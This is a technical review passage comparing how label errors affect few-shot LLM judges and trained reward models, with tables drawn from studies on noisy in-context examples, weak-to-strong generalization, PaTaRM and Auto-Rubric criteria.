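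The effect on pairwise accuracy would depend on how accurate the judge was to begin with. If the responses appear in random order, A should win half the time. A judge that picks A 79.5% of the time is therefore wrong on at least 29.5% of pairs, so its accuracy can't exceed 70.5%. That limit would make little difference to a judge that was right only 65% of the time, but one that was right 85% of the time would lose at least 14.5 percentage points. A more accurate judge probably has fewer borderline verdicts to change, though, so the same prompt might shift it less.

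A bias towards A also distorts results differently from a bias towards yes. When a developer compares two chatbots and randomises the order of their answers, the bias helps each chatbot equally often. It pulls the measured win rate towards 50% instead of inflating one chatbot's score, so a real difference is harder to detect.

The design of the prompt can limit where an error has an effect. He et al. first ask their judge whether the annotator prefers either response and, if so, then ask which one. The examples for the second question leave out neutral verdicts. Reversing an A to a B therefore changes the balance of labels only in the second prompt, because A and B both count as a preference in the first. An error that turns a neutral verdict into an A affects both prompts.

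### Wrong labels in retrieved examples

So far, the judge has used the same few examples for every case. Many systems instead search a large labelled pool for cases similar to the one being judged and put those in the prompt. This usually improves accuracy when the labels are correct, but it also gives wrong labels more influence.

Kang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, flipped up to half the labels in such a pool and gave each model ten retrieved examples per case. The table shows the accuracy of two 7-billion-parameter models on tasks with two possible labels, when the retriever picked the texts most similar to the case.

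| Wrong labels in the pool (e) | Llama 2, hate speech | Mistral, hate speech | Llama 2, paraphrase | Mistral, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71.4% | 74.6% | 70.3% | 72.3% |
| 10% | 69.7% | 71.5% | 70.6% | 72.1% |
| 20% | 67.5% | 67.5% | 69.1% | 70.3% |
| 30% | 64.7% | 65.9% | 66.9% | 67.9% |
| 40% | 56.9% | 57.5% | 59.1% | 62.3% |
| 50% | 55.8% | 57.5% | 60.0% | 62.3% |

At 20% wrong labels, the models lost 4 to 7 points on hate speech and 1 to 2 points on paraphrases. The steepest drop in every column came between 30% and 40% wrong labels. Small differences between rows may be due to chance, especially for the paraphrase task, which had only 408 test cases.

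A different retriever changed the result. On the hate speech task, a trained retriever called EPR mostly returned non-hateful posts as examples. With those, Llama 2 scored only 59.5% when all the labels in the pool were correct and 60.0% when 30% were wrong. The model looks robust here mainly because it gained so little from the examples even when their labels were correct.

*Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (Bodner, 2026) reports a broader test, run in November 2026. Decision models are commercial classifiers that estimate how likely each label on a given list is to fit a text. For each case, Bodner retrieved the 20 most similar texts from a labelled pool and put up to three per label in the request.

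Wrong labels did more harm when they were similar to the correct one. When Bodner gave 30% of the pool wrong labels chosen at random, a model called Jev lost 3.9 points of accuracy. When the wrong labels came from the options most similar to the correct one, Jev lost 7.0 points. With 10% of the pool mislabeled in this second way, it lost only 1.8 points, and the examples still improved its accuracy by 8.1 points overall. People presumably confuse similar options more often than they make random errors, so tests with random errors may understate the harm in tasks with many options.

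Six other decision models lost an average of 12.6 points when 30% of the example labels were confusable errors, with a range of 4.4 to 29.0. Four of them did worse than with no examples. A general-purpose chat model, which is closer to a typical judge, lost 11.7 points on the one dataset Bodner tested it on. The losses were about as large on private datasets that none of the models could have seen in training.

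Wrong examples hurt the model more on cases where it was already unsure. Jev lost 15.5 points on cases where its top probability without examples was between 0.5 and 0.8, and 5.3 points where it was higher. If a pairwise judge behaves the same way, wrong examples should do the most harm on close pairs.

#### Why agreement between errors matters

Bodner then looked at cases where the prompt contained three correct examples of the right option. On easy cases, mislabeling one of the three lowered Jev's accuracy by 2.9 points, mislabeling two lowered it by 11.4, and mislabeling all three lowered it by 38.2. Two correct examples could largely outweigh one wrong one, as the Bayesian account of in-context learning predicts.

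On average, judges lost 13.1 points less when correct examples were deleted than when those examples were given wrong labels. So most of the harm came from the false evidence rather than the loss of true evidence. Wrong labels also did more harm when they all named the same rival option than when they named different ones. Jev lost 13.2 points more, and the six other models lost 6.3 points more on average.

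This second result is a problem for the simplest Bayesian model, in which each example adds a fixed amount of evidence. Bodner fitted such a model, which also gave more weight to more similar examples. It predicted an extra loss of 6.7 points when the errors agreed, about half of what Jev lost. Wrong examples that agree therefore seem to do more damage than the sum of their separate effects.

A yes/no judge has only two possible verdicts, so wrong labels on similar cases with the same correct verdict always agree. For example, if a judge retrieves four confident but false answers and annotators mistakenly accepted three of them, all three errors support accepting the next such answer. In a pairwise judge, the label A or B depends on the order of the responses, so wrong labels on similar pairs may differ. However, they can still reflect the same wrong rule. If annotators often preferred answers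 with made-up links, a judge comparing a new pair with such links could retrieve several examples that all reward them, even if the winning answer is A in some and B in others.

#### Why retrieval increases exposure

A model may copy the label of an example that closely matches the new case. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show this with Llama 2 in *On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation*. They asked it for the smallest structural and functional units of living things and included a similar example about the smallest unit of an organ. The model answered "Cells" when that was the example's answer, and "Earth" when they changed the example's answer to "Earth".

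On six question-answering and coding datasets, the retrieval methods tested lost their advantage over random examples once the pool contained wrong answers. Eight examples then generally gave worse results than two. These tasks required the model to write an answer, so it could copy from the wrong answers in the examples. The results are most relevant to judges whose examples include written explanations. For a judge that returns only a verdict, the classification results are probably a better guide.

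Retrieval may also select wrong labels more often than random selection does, because annotators make more mistakes on hard pairs. If a retriever matches hard pairs with other hard pairs, the judge gets its least reliable examples on the cases where it most needs help. In the 2020 study of Reddit summaries, the estimated error rate was 11% on easy pairs and 23% on hard ones. With eight examples per prompt, at least half the labels would be wrong for about 9% of the hard pairs but fewer than 1% of the easy ones. This calculation assumes that the retriever matches pairs by difficulty, and one that matches only by topic may not.

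A fixed prompt contains only a few labels, so a developer can check them by hand. When examples are retrieved from a pool for each case, any label in the pool can affect a verdict, and a wrong label on a very typical case may appear in many prompts.

Retrieval does make the average result more stable. When Kang and colleagues repeated their test with ten different random sets of wrong labels, the standard deviation of Llama 2's accuracy was typically only about one point. Each test case had its own examples, so the errors spread out over the test set, whereas errors in a fixed prompt affect every case. But stable average accuracy doesn't make individual verdicts reliable, and a developer who repeats the test and gets the same score may wrongly conclude that the labels are fine.

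Decision models don't always move towards the labels in their examples. Perplexity's Decider Flash, one of six models Bodner tested, scored 98.9% on a set of lease clauses without examples and 28.0% with three correct ones. When the same examples had wrong labels, it scored 96.9%. Bodner has no explanation for this. The case is extreme, but it shows why one model's results are a poor basis for predicting how another will respond to wrong examples.

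### Flipping the labels on preference pairs

Only one published experiment appears to have reversed preference labels in the examples given to a model that compares responses. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) studies personalised reward models, which read some of a user's earlier preference pairs before they score new responses. When the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected labels in some of those pairs and left the text as it was, the model's prediction seldom changed.

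The researchers compared training accuracy with and without the pairs to check whether the models used them at all, and concluded that they did. The models apparently learned something from the text of the examples but were little affected by which response was marked as the winner. This resembles what Min and colleagues found in classification. It also means that these models' tolerance of wrong labels isn't much of an advantage, because a model that barely reacts to a reversed preference can't be learning much from a correct one.

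This evidence has limits for prompted judges because the reward models in the study were trained for this task. The experiment also counted changed predictions rather than lost accuracy, and those changes may have been for better or worse. No published study seems to have flipped a rising share of the preference labels in an ordinary pairwise judge's prompt and measured the judge's pairwise accuracy over many draws of examples.

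Preference pairs may also be harder to learn from than classified texts. A labelled review only requires a model to connect one text with a familiar word such as "positive". With a preference pair, the model has to compare two long responses, work out why one is better, and apply that reason to a new pair, where the better response may have the other letter. Failure at any of these steps could explain why reversed labels hardly affected the personalised reward models. A stronger judge that managed all of them would gain more from correct labels, but wrong labels could also harm it more.

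## Which of the two loses less accuracy at the same error rate?

At realistic error rates, a few-shot judge probably loses fewer points of accuracy than a reward model, mainly because it gained fewer from the labels. A reward model trained on good labels is often more accurate than the judge, so it can lose more points and still be ahead. The difference in loss is clearer near e = 50%, where a standard reward model falls to chance but a judge can still use its zero-shot ability.

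This answer is tentative because it combines experiments that each lack part of a fair test. A fair test would build both scorers from the same base model and draw their labels from the same pool, so that both get the same label errors. It would measure accuracy on correctly labeled test pairs and repeat the test with new draws of examples. It would also report the base model's zero-shot accuracy, to distinguish a judge that tolerates label errors from one that ignores its examples.

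It is harder to decide how many labels the judge and the reward model should each get. If both get the same 16 examples, the evidence is equal, but the reward model has far too little data to average out errors. If the judge gets 8 and the reward model gets 50,000, each works as it would in practice, but the result depends on the amount of data as well as the method.

### The same 16 examples, in a prompt or in training

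*Investigating the Learning Behaviour of In-context Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compares putting 16 labelled examples in a language model's prompt with training the model's weights on the same examples. The comparison covers three models and six text classification tasks, with between 0% and 100% of the labels wrong. The table gives average macro-F1 scores on correctly labelled test cases. Macro-F1 is measured on a 100-point scale and gives rare classes the same weight as common ones.

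| Model | Method | 0% wrong | 25% wrong | 50% wrong | Change from 0% to 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Prompted | 37.9 | 36.4 | 32.0 | −1.5 |
| GPT-2 Large | Trained | 47.1 | 39.5 | 35.9 | −7.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | Prompted | 40.0 | 40.6 | 36.2 | +0.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | Trained | 45.6 | 39.1 | 35.6 | −6.5 |
| GPT-J | Prompted | 47.3 | 42.0 | 36.3 | −5.3 |
| GPT-J | Trained | 44.8 | 41.2 | 36.8 | −3.6 |

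Wang and colleagues conclude that prompting is less sensitive to wrong labels than training, based on the slope of accuracy over the whole range of error rates. For the two GPT-2 models, each additional percentage point of wrong labels lowered accuracy by about 0.09 points with prompting and 0.17 with training. For GPT-J, the largest model, the two declines were almost the same, at 0.19 and 0.20.

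At realistic error rates, the order reverses for GPT-J, and the prompted version loses slightly more accuracy than the trained one. Scores varied so much between tasks that a gap of under two points means little, but the trend across model sizes matters because prompting's advantage shrank as the models grew, and today's judges are far more capable than GPT-J. The slope over the full range of error rates is also a poor guide when labels are binary. Once most labels are wrong, a model that learns well from its examples should score badly, so a flat slope can mean that it learned little.

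The trained models learned little on the three two-way tasks, which most resemble preference labels. With every label correct, trained GPT-J scored 47.2 and prompted GPT-J scored 54.0, while random guessing would score about 50. With scores this close to chance, neither had much accuracy to lose to label errors. Without a zero-shot baseline, we also can't tell how much of the 54.0 came from the labels.

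Wang and colleagues suggest that training amplifies wrong labels because the model fits them individually. That is plausible with 16 examples, which a model of any of these sizes can easily memorise, but less so for a reward model that sees tens of thousands of pairs once each.

### Five labels in a prompt against a full training set

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) gave each method a more natural amount of data. They tested whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new cases, and gave those labels, mistakes included, to larger models from the GPT-4 family. A larger model either saw five of the labelled cases in its prompt or trained on the full set.

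On seven yes/no tasks on subjects such as science, social situations and ethics, the results depended on the size of the larger model. Few-shot prompting with the weak labels worked poorly for small models but matched or beat plain fine-tuning for the largest ones. Wrong labels in the prompt still did harm, since five weak labels gave worse results than five correct ones.

Fine-tuning with an added "confidence loss" generally did better than either. This loss replaces part of each training label with the model's own current prediction, so the model can keep a high-confidence answer when the label differs. In effect, the trained model can use what it learned before fine-tuning, much as a prompted model does, while still learning from the whole dataset.

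Burns and colleagues used the same models for both methods, measured accuracy against correct labels and plotted zero-shot accuracy too, so their experiment meets more of the conditions for a fair test than most. But they compared the methods' final accuracy, not how much accuracy each lost as the error rate rose. A prompted model could win that comparison because it was already more accurate with no label errors.

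Burns and colleagues also conjecture that their set-up favors prompting over fine-tuning, because the models had probably read similar questions in their pretraining data. This is a serious problem for their purpose of supervising future systems on tasks those systems have never been shown. It is less serious for a chatbot judge, which has usually already learned from human preferences.

#### Passing on a standard without the mistakes

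In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) studied what a model picks up from flawed examples. They had small models answer questions in the style of a pirate. The small models got the style right but many of the facts wrong. For example, one said that John Wayne played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, but it was Paul Newman.

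The team then taught GPT-3.5-Turbo the style in two ways. In the first, they fine-tuned it directly on the flawed answers. In the second, they put some flawed answers in its prompt, had it answer the remaining questions, and fine-tuned it on its own answers. With other pirate answers in its prompt, GPT-3.5-Turbo named Paul Newman, in pirate style.

Direct fine-tuning made the model's answers substantially less accurate, and the drop was larger when the small model was worse. Models trained on the rewritten answers kept about the same accuracy or improved slightly. The same pattern appeared in mathematics, where fine-tuning GPT-3.5-Turbo on a weak model's solutions often made it worse.

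The team also trained GPT-4o-mini and had GPT-4o rate its answers to 100 factual questions for accuracy on a scale of 1 to 10. After training on rewritten answers, GPT-4o-mini averaged 7.1 to 7.6, depending on which small model had supplied the examples. When the flawed answers instead trained an intermediate model, which then taught GPT-4o-mini, it averaged 2.9 to 5.3, though this method passed on the pirate style slightly better for three of the four small models.

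Wrong examples did much less harm in a prompt than when a model was trained on them, but both methods end in fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't compare a prompted judge with a trained one. The task also suits prompting unusually well. The small models got the style right and made mistakes about facts the stronger model knew, so the stronger model could copy the style and ignore the mistakes. But a wrong preference label is a mistake about the standard itself, so a judge can't learn the standard from that label and ignore the mistake.

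Somerstep and colleagues also offer a theory of the difference, for a simplified model that predicts numbers. If the labels are biased, the error from direct fine-tuning has a lower limit that more data can't remove. In a prompt, the examples only have to show which of several concepts the model should apply. The weight it puts on the wrong concepts then shrinks roughly as

e^(−ρn)

where n is the number of examples, e is here the base of natural logarithms, and ρ is smaller when the labels are worse. For random noise, ρ is inversely proportional to the total variance of the labels. Doubling the variance therefore doubles the number of examples needed but does not prevent the model from finding the right concept.

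This result depends on two assumptions. The model must have already learned the right concept, and the label errors must not resemble any wrong concept. The second assumption excludes some of the errors that matter most for preference data. If annotators tend to pick longer answers, their mistakes fit the wrong concept "longer is better", which any capable judge has already learned.

### Training the prompt and leaving the weights alone

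Some methods train a few added vectors that act as a prompt and keep the model's own weights fixed. *Context Tuning for In-Context Optimization* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) compares two of these, prefix tuning and context tuning, with ordinary in-context learning when up to 75% of the labels are replaced with wrong options. Prefix tuning usually starts from vectors unrelated to the examples. Context tuning, which the paper introduces, starts from the model's internal representation of the examples and improves it by gradient steps.

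Context tuning was the most accurate of the three at every error rate, both on a set of 26 language tasks and on MMLU, an exam with 57 subjects. This is good evidence that training on 16 labels, some of them wrong, doesn't have to be worse than putting them in a prompt. It doesn't establish which method lost the least accuracy, because context tuning was already ahead when every label was correct.

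| Benchmark and model | Zero-shot | In-context learning | Prefix tuning | Context tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 language tasks, GPT-2 | 34.9% | 35.6% | 42.0% | 44.2% |
| MMLU, Llama 3.2-3B | 35.8% | 41.2% | 39.9% | 43.7% |

The table gives accuracy with correct labels. On the language tasks, in-context learning was only 0.7 points more accurate than using no examples, so wrong labels could hardly lower its accuracy. A flat accuracy curve on those tasks would therefore not be evidence of robustness to label errors.

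A 75% error rate on four-option questions is equivalent to e = 50% on two-way labels. Replacing 75% of the labels with a random wrong option makes all four options equally likely, so the labels carry no information. At a 25% error rate, the right option still appears nine times as often as any particular wrong one, compared with three times as often for two-way labels. Robustness to a given error rate on exam questions is therefore weaker evidence than it seems of robustness on preference pairs. And since none of the three methods changes the model's weights, the experiment captures only some of the differences between a judge and a reward model.

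### Flipped preference labels

The experiments so far used classification, exam questions or written answers. In *PaTaRM*, Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025) used real preference pairs and a real Bradley-Terry reward model, but they did not test a few-shot judge. They compared the standard reward model with PaTaRM, their own generative reward model that writes criteria and an assessment before it scores a response. Both started from Qwen3, a family of open models.

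PaTaRM first trains on written assessments to learn the format. It then scores each response in a pair several times, and reinforcement learning rewards the scores that put the chosen response above the rejected response's average score.

With 10% to 20% of labels flipped, PaTaRM's best accuracy on RewardBench was higher than with none flipped, while the Bradley-Terry model's declined steadily. Jian and colleagues suggest that a few wrong labels stop PaTaRM from relying on superficial patterns too early, but they don't test this. Chance is a simpler explanation, because they report the highest accuracy reached during training, and random variation between checkpoints can easily move that by a few tenths of a point. Choosing the best checkpoint also requires clean test labels, which a developer with noisy data may not have.

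Their results for a more ordinary generative model, which reads both responses and names the better one, support the simpler explanation. The table gives this model's accuracy on RewardBench at several points in training.

| Labels flipped | Step 0 | Step 32 | Step 64 | Step 128 | Step 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81.4% | 83.4% | 86.2% | 87.2% | 86.5% |
| 20% | 81.4% | 82.5% | 84.0% | 86.6% | 87.2% |
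| 50% | 81.4% | 53.0% | 51.7% | 49.9% | 49.9% |

With 20% of the labels flipped, this model learned more slowly, but its peak was within a tenth of a point of its peak without flips. So tolerance of mild label noise does not seem to depend on PaTaRM's training method.

The Bradley-Terry model's decline does not necessarily make it less accurate than PaTaRM. With no flipped labels, its 8-billion-parameter version scored 86.3% on RewardBench and PaTaRM scored 84.3%, so it could lose two points and still match that score.

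#### What survives when half the labels are wrong

When half the labels were flipped, the Bradley-Terry model and the ordinary generative model both fell to chance accuracy. PaTaRM's accuracy dropped at first and then recovered. Those labels contained no information about which responses were better, so whatever accuracy PaTaRM had must have come from earlier training.

That makes it important whether the first training stage used clean labels. Jian and colleagues don't state this outright, but their data suggest that it did. The ordinary generative model has identical accuracy at step 0 in all three rows of the table, so the flips evidently began in the second stage. PaTaRM probably followed the same procedure. Even if the team had flipped labels earlier, it would have filtered out most of the errors, because it kept only pairs in which a 72-billion-parameter model scored the chosen response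 more than two points above the rejected one.

Most of PaTaRM's surviving ranking ability probably predates both training stages. Jian and colleagues credit the first stage with it, but the untrained 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model already reached 78.1% on RewardBench when prompted to score responses with no examples. After the first stage, PaTaRM reached 78.3%.

PaTaRM's recovery is therefore evidence that it can retain knowledge while training on useless labels. The ordinary generative model lacked this advantage. It started at 81.4% and lost nearly all of its lead over chance within 32 steps, even though it could write out its judgments. The developers ran these tests on their own method, and it would be useful for another team to repeat them with a few-shot judge included.

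### How far can each of them fall?

The best argument for the judge is that deleting bad examples from its prompt restores its zero-shot accuracy. A trained model can't be restored this way, and bad labels can leave it less accurate than it was before training. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), for example, a small Qwen2 model classified 70.0% of reviews correctly before fine-tuning and 57.7% after fine-tuning with 40% of labels flipped. Similarly, Burns and colleagues found that some models trained on chess puzzles by a much weaker supervisor did worse than the same models without puzzle training.

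However, a judge is protected only if someone notices the problem and removes the examples. Until then, it can do worse than it would with no examples, as several of Bodner's classifiers did.

The main argument for the reward model is that random errors largely cancel out over tens of thousands of labels, whereas a judge with four or eight examples depends on which ones it gets. In the study by Ahmad and colleagues, one more "yes" among four examples was associated with a rise of about 30 points in the judge's acceptance rate on one dataset. A single label should not have a comparable effect on a reward model.

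We can roughly estimate the error rate at which the judge's zero-shot skill starts to outweigh the reward model's averaging. When Jian and colleagues tested both without flipped labels, the Bradley-Terry model scored 36.3 points above chance on RewardBench, and the zero-shot judge built on the same Qwen3 model scored 28.1 points above. The reward model would therefore fall to the judge's level after losing about 23% of its lift over chance. Afsharrad and colleagues' reward model, which was about the same size, lost 25% of its lift on the same benchmark at e = 23%. Wu's smaller model, trained on far more pairs, lost 26% when 30% of its labels were flipped.

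The few-shot prompted judge and the trained reward model would be about equally accurate at an error rate somewhere between 20% and 30%. This is within the range of estimates for human labels and close to the 25% estimated for HH-RLHF. At 10%, the reward model should still be more accurate. The estimate applies one study's loss curve to another study's model and ignores errors that were already in the training data, so the true crossing point could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower.

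Two other results suggest that it could come earlier. The zero-shot judge in this comparison scored each response separately, and judges often do better when they see both. Jian and colleagues list GPT-4o at 79.0% on RewardBench when it scored responses one at a time and 86.7% when it compared them, although the two figures come from different set-ups. On RM-Bench, which varies the style of the responses, the Bradley-Terry model scored slightly below the untrained model even when it was trained without flips (70.3% against 71.0%).

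#### Points lost and gains lost

Whether a judge is more robust than a reward model also depends on what we count as a loss of accuracy. The table compares the reward model trained by Afsharrad and colleagues with a few-shot classifier from *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*. Both use a version of Llama-3.1-8B, but the tasks differ. *Semantic Anchors* measures the classifier's accuracy only with all eight labels right or all eight wrong, so the values in between are linear interpolations.

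| | Reward model | Few-shot classifier, 8 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no labels | 50.0% (chance) | 69.5% (zero-shot) |
| Accuracy with correct labels | 84.3% | 79.3% |
| Accuracy at e = 11% | 80.4% | about 76% |
| Accuracy at e = 23% | 75.7% | about 73% |
| Points lost at e = 23% | 8.6 | about 6 |
| Share of the gain from labels lost at e = 23% | 25% | about 62% |

The few-shot classifier loses fewer points of accuracy but a much larger share of the accuracy its labels had added. The loss in points tells a developer who already has a judge how much accuracy is at risk, while the share is more useful for deciding whether to put noisy labels in the prompt. At e = 37%, the estimated gain from the eight examples is zero.

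At low error rates, the classifier probably loses less accuracy than the straight line implies, because few prompts contain several wrong examples that agree. The comparison with the reward model is only an illustration, since classifying texts is a different task from comparing two chatbot answers.

### Random and systematic errors

Nearly all of these results are for random errors, which are the easiest kind for a reward model to handle. Averaging over many labels doesn't remove errors that follow a pattern the model can learn.

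Burns and colleagues found signs of this when they trained reward models on ChatGPT preference data. A strong model trained on a weak model's labels usually closed only about 10% of the gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels, and almost never more than 20%. On other language tasks, it often closed half the gap or more.

When the supervisor was much weaker than the reward model, accuracy against the correct labels often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. The model was learning to predict the supervisor's mistakes. It can't have been memorising individual labels, because it had not seen any pair twice. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, a model that fits the weak labels perfectly would be no better than the supervisor.

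Larger models copied the supervisor's errors less often than smaller ones did. But those errors came from small language models, and a large model may imitate human mistakes more easily because it was trained on so much human writing. The reward-modelling experiment did not include a prompted judge, so we don't know whether five weak preference labels in a prompt would have done better.

A short prompt at least contains fewer systematic errors. In the earlier example, made-up links lead annotators to mislabel 70% of the pairs in a tenth of the data, so 7% of all labels are wrong for this reason. A prompt with eight random examples has a 56% chance of containing none of these errors and a 10% chance of containing two or more. A reward model's 160,000 training pairs would include about 11,200 of them, and the model would almost certainly learn to reward the links.

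The judge may still prefer the links, because errors from its own training can affect any comparison. The untrained Qwen3 model scored only 78.1% on RewardBench, even with no bad labels in its prompt. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, it was wrong 37% of the time and the Bradley-Terry model 44%, so training on preference labels had not removed this weakness and may have made it worse.

Correct examples may not fix such errors either, since they can only correct a bias if they contradict it. If a judge favours long answers, and the better answer is also the longer one in all eight examples, the eight correct labels will confirm the bias. A random set of thousands of pairs would contain many in which the shorter answer is better, so a reward model's training data would include evidence against the bias, provided the annotators labelled those pairs correctly.

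If the test labels contain the same errors, whichever of the two sees through them will appear to have lost accuracy.

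## How many examples does each need, and how many to test it?

A few-shot judge gets most of its improvement from the first few labelled examples, and some judges don't improve at all. A reward model keeps improving over tens of thousands of labelled pairs, though more and more slowly. Random label errors increase both the number of labels needed to train a reward model and the number of pairs needed to test either a judge or a reward model, by about the same factor.

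### What more examples buy a prompted judge

He and colleagues compared prompts with one, two, four and eight examples, all from the annotator whose verdicts the judge had to predict. The table averages their results over four language models and several kinds of prompt, some of which added the annotator's spoken reasons or a log of clicks.

| Examples (k) | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
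| 0 | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| 1 | 44.4% | 49.1% |
| 2 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| 4 | 50.0% | 51.9% |
| 8 | 50.3% | 51.9% |

The judges did slightly worse with one example than with none, perhaps because a single example always favours one verdict. Going from one example to four added 5.6 points on harmlessness and 2.8 on helpfulness. Going from four to eight added only 0.3 points on harmlessness and nothing on helpfulness. Each task had 1,260 test judgments, so 0.3 points is about four judgments.

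Adding the annotator's reasons to the labels helped more than adding examples. It raised average accuracy by 1.6 points on harmlessness, to 50.5%, and by 3.6 points on helpfulness, to 53.7%. Examples from other annotators gave 45.0% and 47.1% on nearly the same test items, no better than a prompt without examples. So the judges were mostly learning one person's habits. A judge that has to match a broadly shared standard may have less to learn, because its earlier training already covers that standard.

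*From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports results that fit this explanation. (This is a different team from the Xie and colleagues who worked out the reward model's gradient.) As a baseline for their own method, they gave six judges five preference pairs as examples and tested them on four public benchmarks. Average accuracy fell by 1.0 to 2.5 points for five of the judges and rose by 0.9 points for GPT-4o. For a strong judge on a familiar standard, the best number of examples may well be zero, in which case adding examples brings no benefit to offset the harm from a wrong label.

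Examples can also make a judge more consistent without making it more accurate. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each of 80 questions twice and asked GPT-4 to compare the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times for 52 questions with no examples in the prompt and for 62 with three. They warned that high consistency may not mean high accuracy. One of the three examples was a tie, and when two answers are nearly equal, a judge that calls more ties will automatically look more consistent. The longer prompt also cost four times as much to run.

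*Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested up to 128 examples. GPT-4o graded another model's answers to school maths problems on a scale of 1 to 10. Without examples, nearly half of its ratings changed when it graded the same answers again. Its ratings became more repeatable with more examples, but only if the examples included written reasons. GPT-4o had produced the ratings and reasons in those examples, so they held no information about what people prefer, and GPT-4o also judged whether the many-shot evaluations were better. The study is good evidence that such examples make ratings more repeatable, but weak evidence that they make ratings more accurate. Many examples with wrong labels might improve repeatability just as much.

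Adding too many examples to a prompt can lower accuracy. Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models*, found that accuracy on maths problems rose with the first examples, peaked and then fell, dropping sharply beyond about 900 examples even in models built for long inputs. Three examples in the prompt did as well as training the model on 5,000, but accuracy kept improving with more training data while it fell with more prompt examples. Solving maths problems is a different task from judging, and the three examples probably mainly showed models that could already do some maths what an answer should look like. A preference pair contains two full responses, so if prompt length causes the decline, a judge's accuracy may start to fall after fewer examples.

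### Seventy pairs turned into written criteria

Xie and colleagues' method, Auto-Rubric, uses preference pairs to write instructions for the judge instead of showing it the pairs. A language model reads one pair with its label and writes criteria that explain why the chosen response is better. A judge then applies those criteria to the same pair. If its verdict doesn't match the label, the model revises the criteria and tries again, up to ten times.

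The next step selects a small set from all the criteria. The program turns each criterion into a vector that represents its meaning. It then adds criteria one at a time, always taking the one that most increases the set's coding rate:

C = ½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²m))

Here the columns of E are the vectors of the m criteria in the set, I is the identity matrix and ε is a tolerance (not the flip probability of earlier sections). The coding rate is high when the vectors point in different directions, so adding a near-duplicate criterion barely raises it. Xie and colleagues processed ten pairs at a time and stopped after 70, when new criteria no longer raised the rate by a useful amount. About 60 criteria remained, and the method grouped them under five headings, such as factual accuracy, clarity and compliance with the user's requirements. The judge receives this list and no example pairs.

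The table compares the result with those of other judges and trained reward models. RewardBench 2 is a harder successor to RewardBench, and the last column averages scores on it and three other benchmarks.

| Scorer | Preference pairs used | RewardBench 2 | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, zero-shot | 0 | 74.4% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, five examples | 5 | 72.6% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard prompt | 0 | 78.9% | 82.3% |
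| Qwen3-8B, Auto-Rubric criteria | 70 | 80.9% | 84.6% |
| Skywork reward model on Qwen3-8B | 26 million | 78.2% | 82.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, zero-shot | 0 | 43.8% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Auto-Rubric criteria | 70 | 45.4% | 61.8% |
| Skywork reward model on Llama-3.1-8B | about 40 million | 86.5% | 90.9% |

The criteria raised Qwen3-8B's score on RewardBench 2 by 6.5 points, while five plain examples lowered it by 1.8. The choice of starting pairs made little difference to the method. Over five runs with different pairs, Qwen3-8B averaged 80.8% with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, so its scores varied much less than they do with few-shot prompts.

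The labels probably account for only part of the improvement. The Arena-Hard prompt, a judging instruction that experts wrote without using these pairs, gave Qwen3-8B about 70% of the improvement that the Auto-Rubric criteria did. With the larger Qwen3-32B, the prompt did slightly better than the criteria on RewardBench 2 (83.2% against 82.3%). But it helps on some benchmarks and hurts on others. It lowered Qwen3-8B's score on the original RewardBench from 92.9% to 85.6%, whereas the Auto-Rubric criteria raised the model's score on all four benchmarks.

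Xie and colleagues report that their judge, using 70 pairs, beat Skywork's reward model, which was trained on 26 million, or about 370,000 times as many. This comparison makes the method look better than it is, mainly because zero-shot Qwen3-8B was already about level with that reward model on average. People and AI models produced Skywork's labels together, so the 26 million are not all human labels. The judge also used more computation, since it reasoned in writing and, on RewardBench 2, took a majority vote over ten runs.

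In the Llama rows, by contrast, Skywork's reward model on Llama-3.1-8B has the highest scores in the table, but Llama-3.1-8B does badly as a prompted judge. The written criteria raise its RewardBench 2 score by only 1.6 points. With training on labels, it scores more than 40 points higher. Written criteria seem to help a model apply judgment it already has. If the model lacks that judgment, 70 pairs are far too few, however they are used.

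#### What happens to a wrong label

Auto-Rubric checks its criteria against each label, which helps when the label is right. Suppose the label for the morning-star pair wrongly favors B, the response that calls Lucifer a planet. The first criteria would probably reward factual accuracy, and the judge would correctly pick A. Because A doesn't match the label, the method would treat this verdict as a failure and revise the criteria until one of them, such as "prefer short, direct answers", makes the judge pick B, or until ten attempts have failed.

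The method rarely fails to produce criteria that match the label. On HelpSteer3, the criteria matched 86.1% of the human labels at the first attempt and 95.8% after revision. On UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4, the match rose from 93.9% to 99.2%. Revision therefore removed about 70% of the judge's initial disagreements with the labels on HelpSteer3 and about 87% on UltraFeedback. If more than 4.2% of the HelpSteer3 labels are wrong, some of the final criteria must support wrong labels.

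The judge applies a wrong criterion to every comparison, whereas a wrong example in a prompt is only one case among several. The selection step may favour wrong criteria, because it selects for differences in meaning without counting how many pairs support each criterion. It could therefore choose an odd rule that fits one wrong label over another version of a sound rule. In a reward model's training data, the correct majority outweighs random errors, but this selection step gives the majority no such advantage. At e = 25%, about 17 or 18 of the 70 pairs would have a wrong label. Grouping the criteria under five headings might reduce the influence of the odd ones, but we don't know by how much.

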